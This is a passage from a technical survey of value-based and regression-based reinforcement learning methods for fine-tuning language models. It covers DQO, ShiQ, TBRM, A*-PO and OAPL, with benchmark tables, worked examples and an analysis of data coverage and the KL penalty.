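Ji and colleagues built the datasets by sampling 20 solutions to each training problem and marking them right or wrong. DPO can use a problem only if it has at least one right and one wrong solution, whereas DQO can also learn from problems with no right solutions. The table gives accuracy on sampled answers for two models of about 7 billion parameters, Gemma 1.1 and a version of Qwen2.5-Math that they had first tuned on long solutions. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, and DRO fits a similar link once per response.

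| Method | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, MATH | Qwen2.5, GSM8K | Qwen2.5, MATH | Qwen2.5, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.9 | 16.1 | 69.3 | 48.8 | 14.3 |
| Fine-tuning on correct samples | 53.2 | 20.8 | 81.1 | 66.1 | 23.1 |
| KTO | 49.3 | 18.6 | 69.5 | 49.7 | 15.6 |
| DPO | 62.8 | 23.4 | 72.0 | 53.1 | 17.4 |
| DRO | 63.0 | 24.1 | 72.6 | 55.4 | 17.0 |
| DQO | 64.0 | 24.8 | 82.0 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

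DQO scores highest in every column, but never leads the runner-up by more than 2.2 points. On Gemma, it beats DRO by 1.0 and 0.7 points, so fitting the link at every token adds little to fitting it once per response. On Qwen2.5, it beats DPO and DRO by a wide margin, but so does plain fine-tuning on correct samples, which needs no values and took about 1 hour to train, compared with 12 for DQO. On a third model, Qwen2-7B, DPO did slightly better than DQO on sampled GSM8K answers, at 85.7% to 85.1%. The tuning also favoured DQO, since Ji and colleagues considered up to 30 combinations of penalty strength and learning rates for DQO and six for DPO.

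Working token by token allows training to use rewards for intermediate steps, which is one argument for it. Ji and colleagues tested this by generating 20 completions from successive prefixes of each wrong solution and rewarding the steps up to the last point from which at least one completion was correct. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by about half a point. On MATH, it rose by 0.3 points with greedy decoding and fell by 0.1 with sampling. These rewards also give partial credit to wrong solutions, which changes the policy that training is meant to reach.

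The value network learned something about where solutions go wrong. In one example, it gave the first four segments of a solution values between 0.60 and 0.80. The value dropped to 0.10 at the first false equation, but rose to 0.47 two segments later, when the model concluded that the problem was contradictory. The example comes from the training set, so the network had already been trained on its outcome.

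### Values in the level of the logits

A second network of this size is expensive, and Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, found a way to do without it. They began with the obvious approach of treating the model's logits as Q-values $q(s,a)$ and minimising the violation of the soft Bellman equation:

$$\Big(\beta\log\sum_{a'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a'|sa)\,e^{q(sa,a')/\beta}-q(s,a)\Big)^2,$$

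with the reward in place of the first term when the text ends at $sa$. With enough data this loss has the right solution, but it suits language models badly. Three changes turn it into ShiQ, short for "shifted Q".

The first reduces the computation needed for sampling. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{q/\beta}$, so if the logits were equal to $q$, the reference model would have to run alongside the trained one during generation. Clavier and colleagues instead define the logits as $\ell=q/\beta+\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which include both the reference model and the penalty strength, so ordinary sampling from them gives the optimal policy.

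The second change fixes the starting point. Let $v_\ell(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\ell(s,a)}$ be the overall level of the logits. Pre-training leaves this level arbitrary, since it doesn't affect the probabilities. Now suppose that every reward is zero. The reference model is then already optimal and should stay as it is. Yet its loss is positive wherever its level changes from one token to the next, so training would start by correcting meaningless levels and might disturb the probabilities in the process. ShiQ avoids this by measuring everything relative to the reference model:

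$$\beta\big(\ell(s,a)-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\big)=\beta\big(v_\ell(sa)-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(sa)\big).$$

Comparing this with the soft Bellman equations shows that the shift in a token's logit, times $\beta$, is soft Q*, and the shift in the overall level, times $\beta$, is soft V*. ShiQ stores the value in the free constant in the logits, so it needs no value head. In the two-token example at $\beta=0.1$, the logit of A rises by 6.0, that of B by 7.7 and the overall level by 7.2. Only the difference of 1.7 between the increases for A and B affects the text.

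The third change replaces the one-step target, which passes a final reward back too slowly. Adding up the equation from position $t$ to the end gives the final loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{ShiQ}}=\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sum_t\Big(r(x,y)-\sum_{k=t}^{T}d_\ell(s_k,a_k)-\beta\big(v_\ell(s_t)-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

This is the squared error $e_t^2$ with $V$ set to the shift in level. Unlike DQO, ShiQ lets the gradient pass through all the later log-ratios and uses no importance weights. Training needs only the reference model's log-probability and level at each token, which a developer can compute once for a fixed dataset.

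Clavier and colleagues prove that the loss has a unique minimiser whose policy is optimal if the data include every response the reference model could produce, which no real dataset does. If every stored response in the two-token example begins with A, the loss is zero for the unchanged reference model with a prompt value of 0.60, but it also approaches zero for a model that almost always writes A, with a prompt value of 0.53. The theorem extends to conversations in which chance affects the next state, but the squared loss is then biased.

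Two small experiments show where ShiQ does better than DPO. In the first, a policy chooses among three options with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, and the data come mostly from the worst option. ShiQ found the optimal probabilities, but DPO converged to the wrong ones because the better option won every simulated comparison, which violates the Bradley-Terry model. In the second, an agent crosses a grid with a reward of 4 along the way and 3 at the goal. Only ShiQ consistently collected both, though DPO also reached the goal when the whole reward of 7 was there.

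The language model experiments used Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. The results appear as training curves, without a table of final scores. On single-turn dialogue, ShiQ did about as well as CoPG, a method that compares the rewards and log-ratios of two whole responses. DPO and a simplified DRO reached lower rewards on helpful and harmless dialogue. On the instruction-following dataset UltraFeedback, DPO reached similar rewards but with a much larger KL divergence. ShiQ's clearest lead was on BFCL-V3, a test of calling software functions over several turns, where it could use each turn's reward separately. The BFCL-V3 test set had only 40 conversations.

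The ablations on helpful and harmless dialogue support two of the three changes. Without the corrected starting point, ShiQ began with a higher loss and reached lower rewards. Without the multi-step target, the reward did not spread back through the text. Clavier and colleagues did not test the first change because of the compute required. But a version with only one squared error per response, at the first position, matched the full method on this task. As in DQO's comparison with DRO, token-level errors made little difference when the only reward came at the end.

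### A value head and new responses

KL-regularised Q-learning, the method of Brown and colleagues, also defines $Q_\theta=d_\theta+V_\theta$, with $V_\theta$ as a small head that starts from random weights. But the current model writes the training texts. Each round collects 192 new responses, computes a target for every token and then passes over the responses four times to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)-G_t)^2\big],\qquad G_t=Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)+\sum_{k=t}^{T}\lambda^{k-t}\big(V_\theta(s_{k+1})-Q_\theta(s_k,a_k)\big).$$

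At the last token, the reward replaces $V_\theta(s_{k+1})$. Training holds the target fixed during the update. The value of the next state is the policy's average Q-value minus its KL penalty. The definition of $Q_\theta$ makes this exactly $V_\theta$, so computing the target doesn't require a sum over the vocabulary. Training requires keeping the same models in memory as PPO: the policy with its value head, the reference model and the reward model.

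Here the best $\lambda$ was about 0.95, the setting that hurt DQO. The tasks may explain the difference, because a summary is much shorter than a worked solution and the final reward passes back through fewer tokens.

The theorem that links this method to a modified PPO has limited bearing on the experiments. If each update moves $Q$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to its target, the equivalent PPO penalises distance from the previous policy with strength $\beta(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Brown and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ throughout, which makes this penalty zero. The theorem also assumes that each round minimises the loss exactly, but in practice each round makes only a few passes over the data. The similar performance of the two methods, reported in the first section, is therefore mainly an empirical finding.

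It held on both tasks over 75,000 responses, with default settings that others had tuned for PPO. Training on summaries took 5 hours and 16 minutes with either method. It is less certain that language-model judges prefer the Q-learned answers. GPT-4o mini compared answers to only 32 prompts per dataset at each penalty strength, so the standard error of each win rate is about 9 points. The Q-learned model won more often at every strength on both datasets, which makes the direction of the preference more believable than any single win rate.

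### When Q-learning fails at planning

DQO and ShiQ were never compared with online policy gradients on language models. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) make a theoretical comparison in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They reduce planning to finding a path through a network of nodes, where each node is a token and the prompt gives the start and the target. For example, each node can stand for an arrangement of coloured blocks and each connection for a legal move. In the main experiments, a one-layer transformer was first trained to imitate random walks between about a fifth of the possible pairs of nodes in a 100-node network. It was then trained by reinforcement learning and tested on pairs not used in training.

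Their Q-learning is cruder than the methods above. It treats the logits as Q-values, takes a hard maximum one token ahead and has no KL penalty. With a reward of 1 for a fully valid path and 0 otherwise, accuracy fell to nearly zero on both training and test pairs.

The proof assumes that the model keeps trying every move during training and that the logits depend only on the current node and the target, which is roughly how the trained transformers behaved. At a stable point, the value of moving to a node equals the best value available from that node. Since the model can write any node next, valid or not, the value of moving to one node must be at least as high as that of moving to any other. This holds for every pair of nodes, so all moves except the final one to the target have equal value, and the model learns nothing about the route.

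This failure comes from combining a one-step maximum with a network whose output doesn't depend on earlier mistakes. The true Q* differs between valid and invalid moves, because no continuation can earn the reward after an invalid one. A network that used the whole path could represent this difference. DQO and ShiQ also learned successfully from rewards given only at the end, using targets that carry the final reward directly to every position.

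Rewarding individual steps also solved the problem for one-step Q-learning. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and subtracted 1 for every move along a connection that doesn't exist. They proved that the value of a valid move then converges to 1 if the target can be reached from the new node. A valid move into a dead end has a value of 0, because the model must later make one invalid move to escape. An invalid move also has a value of 0 if it goes to a node that leads to the target, and -1 if it goes into a dead end.

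With these rewards, Q-learning matched the policy gradient's accuracy on training pairs and clearly exceeded it on new ones. It worked about as well on paths written by the original model as on its own paths. But the policy gradient had only the reward for complete paths, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm and how much from the extra information.

The model trained by policy gradient without a KL penalty reached 100% accuracy on training pairs, then continued to lose diversity until it produced only one path for each pair. As diversity disappeared, accuracy on new pairs began to fall. Wang and colleagues proved that, on average, diversity keeps falling even after every answer is correct, because training reinforces whichever valid path the model samples. Q-learning gives all valid moves the same value, so it doesn't favor one over another.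 Adding a KL penalty to the policy gradient also preserved diversity, but it lowered training accuracy. In the exact solution for right-or-wrong rewards, described in the previous section, this loss of accuracy vanishes as the penalty weakens.

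## Regressing on the optimal value of whole responses

DQO and ShiQ compute an error at every position of a response. Adding up these errors gives one equation per response, in which the only unknown is the value of the prompt. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 train on this equation alone, and they perform about as well as, or somewhat better than, PPO and GRPO on mathematics and code.

### Why the intermediate values cancel

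For a model still in training, the policy-value link from the previous section leaves an error at each token,

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) - d_\theta(s_t,a_t).$$

Each intermediate value appears in two neighbouring errors with opposite signs, so the values cancel as they did from the sum of log-ratios:

$$\sum_t \delta_t = r(x,y) - V(x) - \sum_t d_\theta(s_t,a_t).$$

In the two-token example at $\beta=0.1$, the text B has a soft value of 0.77. If a model estimated it at 0.50 instead, the response "B, then c" would have errors of -0.27 at its first token and +0.27 at its second, which would still sum to zero.

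We can therefore infer little about the individual tokens in a response from its zero total. But if the total is zero for every possible response, the probabilities of whole responses are fixed, and these determine every next-token probability. So with complete data, the response-level equation has the same solution as the token-level equations.

### Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, square this sum and minimise it. They read the prompt's value from $v_\theta(x)$, the overall level of the model's logits at the end of the prompt. Up to a constant factor, the loss of their method, TBRM, is

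$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r(x,y)-\beta v_\theta(x)-\sum_t d_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big].$$

This is ShiQ's error at the first position, except that ShiQ measures the level relative to the reference model. That difference matters less here because the arbitrary levels at later positions cancel along with the values.

TBRM needs neither PPO's value network (its critic) nor GRPO's group of responses, since the logits supply a value and the network learns it across all prompts. A single response does not determine that value, because setting $V(x)$ to the observed reward and leaving the policy unchanged satisfies the equation exactly. Zhang warns that a very flexible predictor can memorise its data in this way. One response per prompt is enough only because similar prompts share the same weights and prompts recur with new responses.

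The experiments also depended less on the value than the derivation suggests. In them, the current model wrote fresh responses for every update. The part of the gradient that changes the probabilities is then, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\Big(r(x,y)-\sum_t d_\theta(s_t,a_t)-\beta v_\theta(x)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\Big].$$

The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ under the model's own responses is zero, so any term that depends only on the prompt drops out. This leaves the ordinary policy gradient of the KL-regularised objective, and an error in $v_\theta(x)$ adds noise to it but no bias. The other part of the gradient moves $\beta v_\theta(x)$ towards the current policy's average penalised reward, which equals the soft value only at the optimum. As tested, TBRM is therefore close to a policy-gradient method with a learned baseline and without PPO's clipping.

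### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers a more ambitious case, in which any behaviour policy may have written the data. It assumes realizability, deterministic text and some technical conditions. Up to logarithmic factors, the learned policy's penalised reward then falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\sqrt{H\,C\,\Big(\varepsilon+\frac{H^2 D}{n}\Big)}.$$

Here $H$ is the length of a response, $n$ is the number of stored responses, $D$ measures the size of the model class, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the loss remained above its minimum after training. Doubling the length requires eight times as many responses for the same bound. The coefficient $C$ grows with the mismatch between the data and the texts that the policies being considered would reach.

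Although the loss squares the error of a whole response, Yuan and colleagues prove that $C$ need only compare the probabilities of the states reached at each position, not those of whole responses. This can make $C$ much smaller in a board game, where many sequences of moves lead to the same position. In plain text generation, however, the state is the entire text so far, so the comparison at the last position still involves whole responses. $C$ can therefore still grow exponentially with length in the setting where the method is used. For example, if a policy gives each token 1.1 times the probability it has in the data, the ratio for a 500-token response is about $5\times10^{20}$.

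### Results against PPO and GRPO

Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models from 2024 on about 17,400 competition problems, with $\beta=0.002$ and responses of up to 2,048 tokens. The table shows accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
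| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

TBRM led by about 1 point in each like-for-like comparison. This lead is smaller than the sampling error of a single benchmark, which is nearly 2 points even for the 500 MATH problems, and PPO was ahead on AIME 2024 with the larger model. The reductions in memory and time are clearer. With one response per prompt, TBRM used a third less GPU memory than PPO and took 22.5% less time per step. It ran 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four responses, but was about 1 point less accurate.

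In October 2026, plain TBRM was tested on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, the loss swung widely and showed no clear downward trend. The model solved 55% of the puzzles at the first attempt and 74% within sixteen, compared with 51% and 74% for a policy gradient that uses the other responses to a prompt as its baseline. Subtracting the average error of the other responses made TBRM's training much steadier. After 150 steps, the share solved within sixteen attempts had risen to 84%, but the share solved at the first attempt had fallen to 46%. The prompt's value is the same for every response in a group, so this subtraction removes it from most of the loss and gives up the feature that let TBRM train on one response per prompt.

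### Estimating the prompt's value in advance

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, take the value out of the network altogether. By the log-average-exponential identity behind Q♯, the soft value of a prompt depends only on the rewards of the reference model's responses. Their method, A*-PO, estimates it once before training. For every training prompt, the reference model writes $N$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$, and the estimate is

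$$\hat V(x)=\beta\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

This stage requires no gradients and runs in parallel. In the second stage, the current model writes one new response per prompt, and training minimises

$$\Big(\sum_t d_\theta(s_t,a_t)-\big(r(x,y)-\hat V(x)\big)\Big)^2.$$

Suppose four reference responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and $\beta=0.5$. The average of the exponentials is $(e^2+3)/4\approx2.60$, so $\hat V=0.5\ln2.60\approx0.48$. A correct response then has an advantage of 0.52, and a wrong one has an advantage of -0.48. The regression therefore multiplies the probability of a correct response by $e^{0.52/0.5}\approx2.84$ and that of a wrong one by 0.39. If the reference model's true success rate is 25%, the new probabilities are 71% for a correct answer and 29% for a wrong one, which sum to 1. If we used the average reward of 0.25 as the value instead, the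 factors would be 4.48 and 0.61, and the probabilities would sum to 1.58, which is impossible for any model.

The estimate is too low on average because the logarithm flattens as its argument grows. A lucky sample raises $\hat V$ by less than an equally unlucky one lowers it. With a true success rate of 25% and $\beta=0.5$, the average estimate is 0.40 from four samples and 0.44 from eight, while the true value is 0.48. A smaller $\beta$ makes the bias worse. At $\beta=0.1$, the average estimate from four samples is 0.61, while the true value is 0.86.

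Much of this bias comes from prompts where every sample fails, which happens 32% of the time with four samples and 10% with eight. The estimate is then 0, so a wrong answer during training has an advantage of 0. The regression therefore keeps that answer's probability the same as under the reference model, and the model learns nothing from the prompt until it happens to solve it. Brantley and colleagues suggest dropping such prompts, arguing that reinforcement learning is unlikely to solve what the reference model never does. Doing so with eight samples cut training time by 28% and gave slightly higher accuracy on MATH. But if the reference model's true success rate on a prompt is 5%, all eight samples fail two times in three, so the filter also discards many problems that the model could learn to solve.

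### Two penalty strengths

In practice, A*-PO uses $\beta_1=0.5$ to estimate the value and $\beta_2=0.001$ in the regression. If $\beta$ were 0.001 in both stages, the four rewards above would give a value of 0.999. Correct answers would then have almost no advantage, and training would almost entirely make wrong answers less likely. With the larger $\beta_1$, training is split more evenly between making correct answers more likely and making wrong answers less likely.

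It also makes the equation impossible to satisfy. A correct answer with an advantage of 0.52 would need a log-ratio of 520, but its probability can rise only about fourfold when the reference model succeeds a quarter of the time. The method still works because an error in $\hat V(x)$ cancels from the average gradient on fresh responses, which is also why TBRM works with a poor value estimate. The error shifts the solution only through repeated updates on the same batch.

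The estimate still affects how well training goes. In ablations on MATH with a 3-billion-parameter model, Brantley and colleagues found that more reference samples gave higher rewards, though accuracy levelled off at eight samples. Results also improved as they lowered $\beta_1$ towards 0.125 from infinity, where the estimate is the plain average.

Their theorem assumes a single $\beta$, realizability, bounded log-ratios, and a reference model that solves every training prompt with at least some fixed probability. Under these assumptions, the average policy over the course of training approaches the optimum without any special exploration. The value-estimation term in the bound shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many samples.

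The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models trained on MATH. REBEL fits the difference between two responses' log-ratios to the difference between their rewards, which cancels the prompt's value. GRPO used only two responses per prompt.

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Training hours, 7B | KL, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.0 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 20.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 20.2 | 0.172 |
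| REBEL | 57.8 | 67.0 | 74.6 | 14.7 | 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 57.8 | 66.2 | 76.2 | 11.0 | 0.078 |

The methods reached similar accuracy, but with the largest model A*-PO took about half as long to train as PPO and GRPO, counting both of its stages. It also stayed closest to the reference model. In a test on long solutions, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and texts of up to 16,384 tokens, average accuracy on four competitions was 21.6% for A*-PO, 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO. Training took 49 hours for A*-PO, 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO.

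### Using a lagged model as the reference

In large training systems, one set of machines generates responses while another updates the weights, so the responses usually come from an older version of the model. Even with identical weights, the generation and training programs can compute slightly different probabilities. PPO and GRPO usually correct for these differences with importance weights, which become noisier as the versions drift apart.

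Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, instead make the lagged model the reference. In their method, OAPL, the model $\mu$ that writes the responses also takes the place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the log-ratio:

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}-\big(r(x,y)-\hat V(x)\big)\Big)^2.$$

OAPL estimates the value from a group of eight responses by $\mu$. The formula requires samples from the reference, and the stored responses now meet that requirement. After a fixed number of updates, OAPL copies the new weights to the writer and deletes all the old responses. Mixing responses from different versions would cause trouble because, as Zhang proves, two different writers with the same reward and the same $\beta$ always imply different optimal policies, so no model can fit both.

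Moving the reference also changes what the method learns. If each round reached its exact solution, two rounds at a given $\beta$ would equal one round at $\beta/2$ from the original model. With $\beta=0.5$, a success rate of 25% would become 71% after one round and 95% after two. OAPL therefore moves steadily towards maximising reward alone, not towards the soft Q* of the original reference model.

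The value estimate matters more with old data, because its errors no longer cancel once the model has moved away from the writer. An estimate that is too low raises the probability of all stored responses to the prompt, including the wrong ones. This is a concern for OAPL, which uses $\beta_1=1$ for the value, $\beta_2=0.001$ in the regression, and the same eight responses for both. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, their advantages are all 0, and the loss only pulls the model back towards the writer.

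The experiments suggest that the method tolerates these flaws. Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics with OAPL, copying the weights every 50 updates. The GRPO baseline used importance weights and data at most one update old. OAPL solved more problems from three 2025 competitions, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts. It also preserved the diversity of the model's outputs, which GRPO reduced. OAPL's training remained stable with a lag of 100 updates. The bars comparing the two methods show each run's best accuracy on the test problems, averaged over three runs, which overstates the accuracy of both methods.

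For code, they started from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and collected data only twice, so the lag reached about 400 updates. The trained model matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder on 279 LiveCodeBench problems. DeepCoder was trained from the same starting point with a modified GRPO and used about 650,000 training responses, while OAPL used about 200,000. The comparison favours OAPL because the researchers reported the best of four checkpoints and used a lower accuracy for DeepCoder than its published 60.6%, which they could not reproduce.

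### Response-level and token-level regression

OAPL's loss is one member of a family that Zhang analyses. All its members fit the log-ratio between the model and the writer $\mu$, but they differ in what they fit it to. The response-level version uses the final reward and aims at the policy

$$\pi(y|x)\propto\mu(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The token-level version uses the writer's ordinary advantage at each token and aims at

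$$\pi(a|s)\propto\mu(a|s)\,e^{A^{\mu}(s,a)/\beta}.$$

The response-level and token-level targets are different policies. When the reference model generates the responses, the response-level target is the soft Q* policy, while the token-level target uses the same values as Controlled Decoding and also avoids the better opening in the two-token example.

A token-level regression can reach the response-level target if it replaces the advantage with the change in soft value. The response-level loss squares the sum of the token errors, while the token-level loss sums their squares, so their gradients differ during training. The token-level loss also requires the soft value of every partial text.

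Using ordinary advantages has a practical attraction, however. Under the writer's own distribution, each token's error averages zero whatever came before it, so the square of the sum equals the sum of the squares on average. Training can therefore again use one number per response. With log-ratios measured against $\mu$, the two versions square

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}-V^*_\beta(x)\qquad\text{(response level)},$$
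$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}-\beta\sum_t\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)(s_t)\qquad\text{(token level)}.$$

The last term in the token-level expression comes from comparing two next-token distributions, so the method needs no value for the prompt and no second response. Unlike the response-level version, the method also remains valid when tools return random results. The final reward can stand in for the writer's Q-value because that Q-value is an average of final rewards. Soft Q* is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, so a single reward cannot stand in for it in the same way. Zhang's comparison is theoretical, and large-scale experiments are still to come.

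### The cost of having no values for partial texts

A response-level loss gives every token in a response the same weight. In the first update of the two-token example, with $\beta=0.1$ and the exact prompt value of 0.717, the loss pushes both tokens of "B, then c" up with a weight of 0.283 and both tokens of "B, then d" down with a weight of 0.717. Since the reference model follows B with d nine times in ten, the average weight on B is -0.617, compared with -0.117 on A. The first updates therefore make the better opening less likely, and B recovers only after c has become common. A loss that used the soft value of B would give B a weight of +0.053 from the start and penalize d instead.

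Enough data corrects this, because the solution is the same, but the data must include many responses that share an opening and then diverge. The drawback may be small for single answers. In the experiments on DQO and ShiQ, computing an error at every token improved little on computing one per response when the only reward came at the end. The drawback is likely to be larger for agents that take many steps, because a single failure at the end doesn't show which tool call caused it.

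Unlike Q♯, TBRM, A*-PO and OAPL also don't train a value network that scores partial responses, which could be used to steer a larger model and pick the best of several finished answers. They provide only the log-ratios, which are accurate token advantages when the fit is exact.

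## What the data must cover

With complete data, the methods above recover soft Q*. Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so a model can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about the rest. The possible error depends on which responses are missing and how well the model can generalize to them from the others.

### A missing response

In the two-token example, suppose a dataset contains many responses that begin with A and many that read "B, then d", but none that read "B, then c". The reward for c could be 1, as before, or 0. Both possibilities produce the same data, so no method can tell them apart, however large the dataset. But Q* for B is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy chooses B 85% of the time in the first case and about 0.25% of the time in the second.

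A model that wrongly treats c as worthless loses 0.19 of penalised reward, while one that wrongly assigns c a reward of 1 loses 0.66. This difference is an argument for assuming the worst about responses missing from the data, which researchers call pessimism. ILQL's expectile and conservatism term offer similar practical protection, but they can't determine c's true reward, and Q-SFT's guaranteed lower bound, $\mu Q^*$, is zero for c in both cases.

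A coverage coefficient measures how close a dataset comes to this situation. For a single target policy, usually the optimal one, it is the largest ratio between a response's probability under that policy and its probability under the behaviour policy:

$$C^{\pi^*}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}.$$

If the reference model generates the example's data, the response "B, then c" has a probability of 0.05 in the data and 0.845 under the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$, so the coefficient is about 17. If the response makes up only one in 2,000 of the texts, the coefficient is 1,690, and if it never occurs, the coefficient is infinite.

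The all-policy coefficient takes the largest ratio over every policy that the network can represent, which makes it far more demanding than single-policy coverage. The policy that always writes "B, then c" has a ratio of 20 on the reference model's data, but another policy might always write A, then a token that the reference model writes after A only once in a million times. That policy has a ratio of 2 million, although it earns only 0.6. A guarantee that needs only single-policy coverage doesn't depend on the ratios of such policies.

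Both coefficients treat every response as unrelated to the others, but networks generalise. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, therefore also use a measure that depends on the set $\mathcal G$ of reward functions that the network can represent:

$$D^2(x,y)=\sup_{g,h\in\mathcal G}\frac{\big(g(x,y)-h(x,y)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(g-h)^2\big]}.$$

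The quantity is large if two candidate functions can nearly agree on the data and still disagree about $y$. If all the functions that fit the data agree about c, the data need not include c. The corresponding single-policy coefficient, $D^2_{\pi^*}$, averages this quantity over the optimal policy's responses.

### Realizability and completeness

Good coverage is of little use if the network can't represent the right function. Realizability is the assumption that it can. Bellman completeness also requires the network to be able to represent the Bellman targets computed from any function it can represent, right or wrong.

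A small case shows why bootstrapped methods usually need the stronger assumption. Suppose a network can represent only two functions for the two-token example. One is Q*, and the other gives B a value of 0.2 and c a value of 0.5.

| | A | B | c after B | d after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The other function | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Targets computed from the other function | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

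Realizability holds because Q* is among the candidates, but completeness fails because neither candidate equals the targets in the last row. Suppose training starts from the wrong function and has unlimited data from the reference model, with B in half of the responses and c in 5%. Measured against the targets, Q* has an average squared error of $0.5\times0.5^2=0.125$, while the wrong function has one of $0.5\times0.3^2+0.05\times0.5^2\approx0.058$. Training therefore keeps the wrong function and computes the same targets again, so it never finds Q* and the model continues to prefer A.

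If Q* were the only candidate, completeness would hold, because the Bellman update maps Q* to itself. Adding a second function broke completeness. Enlarging a network can therefore break completeness, though it never breaks realizability.

Regression on the reference model's completions avoids this problem because its targets are observed rewards, which don't change with the current estimate. The expected squared error of any candidate is unavoidable noise plus its squared distance from the true function, so the true function has the lowest expected error, provided the network can represent it. Zhou and colleagues rely on this for Q♯. Their theorem assumes only realizability, whereas they note that earlier bounds needed conditions such as completeness even for deterministic processes.

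Some methods based on the Bellman equation also avoid this coverage requirement. TBRM and ShiQ minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, letting the gradient pass through both. The correct function satisfies the equation exactly, so it has a lower loss than any function that does not. This holds when the current text and the model's next token fully determine the text that follows. If a user's reply adds randomness, even the correct function differs from its target by a random amount, and squaring that difference can favour a wrong function whose values vary less.

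### What the KL penalty buys

In a single answer, the optimal policy changes the probability of a response by the factor

$$\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}=e^{(r(x,y)-V^*_\beta(x))/\beta}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the soft value, and the factor cannot exceed $e^{1/\beta}$. Data from the reference model therefore always cover the optimal policy to some degree. Without the penalty, the factor has no such limit, because the best policy might always write a single response that the reference model almost never writes.

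The limit of $e^{1/\beta}$ is 22,026 at $\beta=0.1$ and about $10^{43}$ at $\beta=0.01$. For right-or-wrong rewards, there is a better one. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model answers correctly. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every correct response by

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1+p\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}\ \le\ \frac1p.$$

The inequality holds because the probabilities of all correct responses are multiplied by the same factor, and these probabilities, which initially sum to $p$, cannot sum to more than 1.

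| Reference success rate | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.1 | Factor at β = 0.01 | Limit 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 2.50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 2.71 | 957 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 2.72 | about 21,550 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The limit does not depend on the length of the response. It also applies to partial responses, because the probability of a partial response is the sum of the probabilities of its completions. This makes the optimal policy much easier to cover than an arbitrary one, whose ratio can grow exponentially with length.

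In the last row of the table, the factor at $\beta=0.1$ is far below $1/p$ because the penalty prevents a larger change, so even the optimal policy succeeds only 2.2% of the time. Collecting enough data can take many samples even when the coefficient is finite, since the reference model needs about a million attempts to produce one correct answer.

All this protects the learner only if the reference model wrote the data. For another behaviour policy, the ratio splits into two parts:

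$$\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}=\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\times\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}.$$

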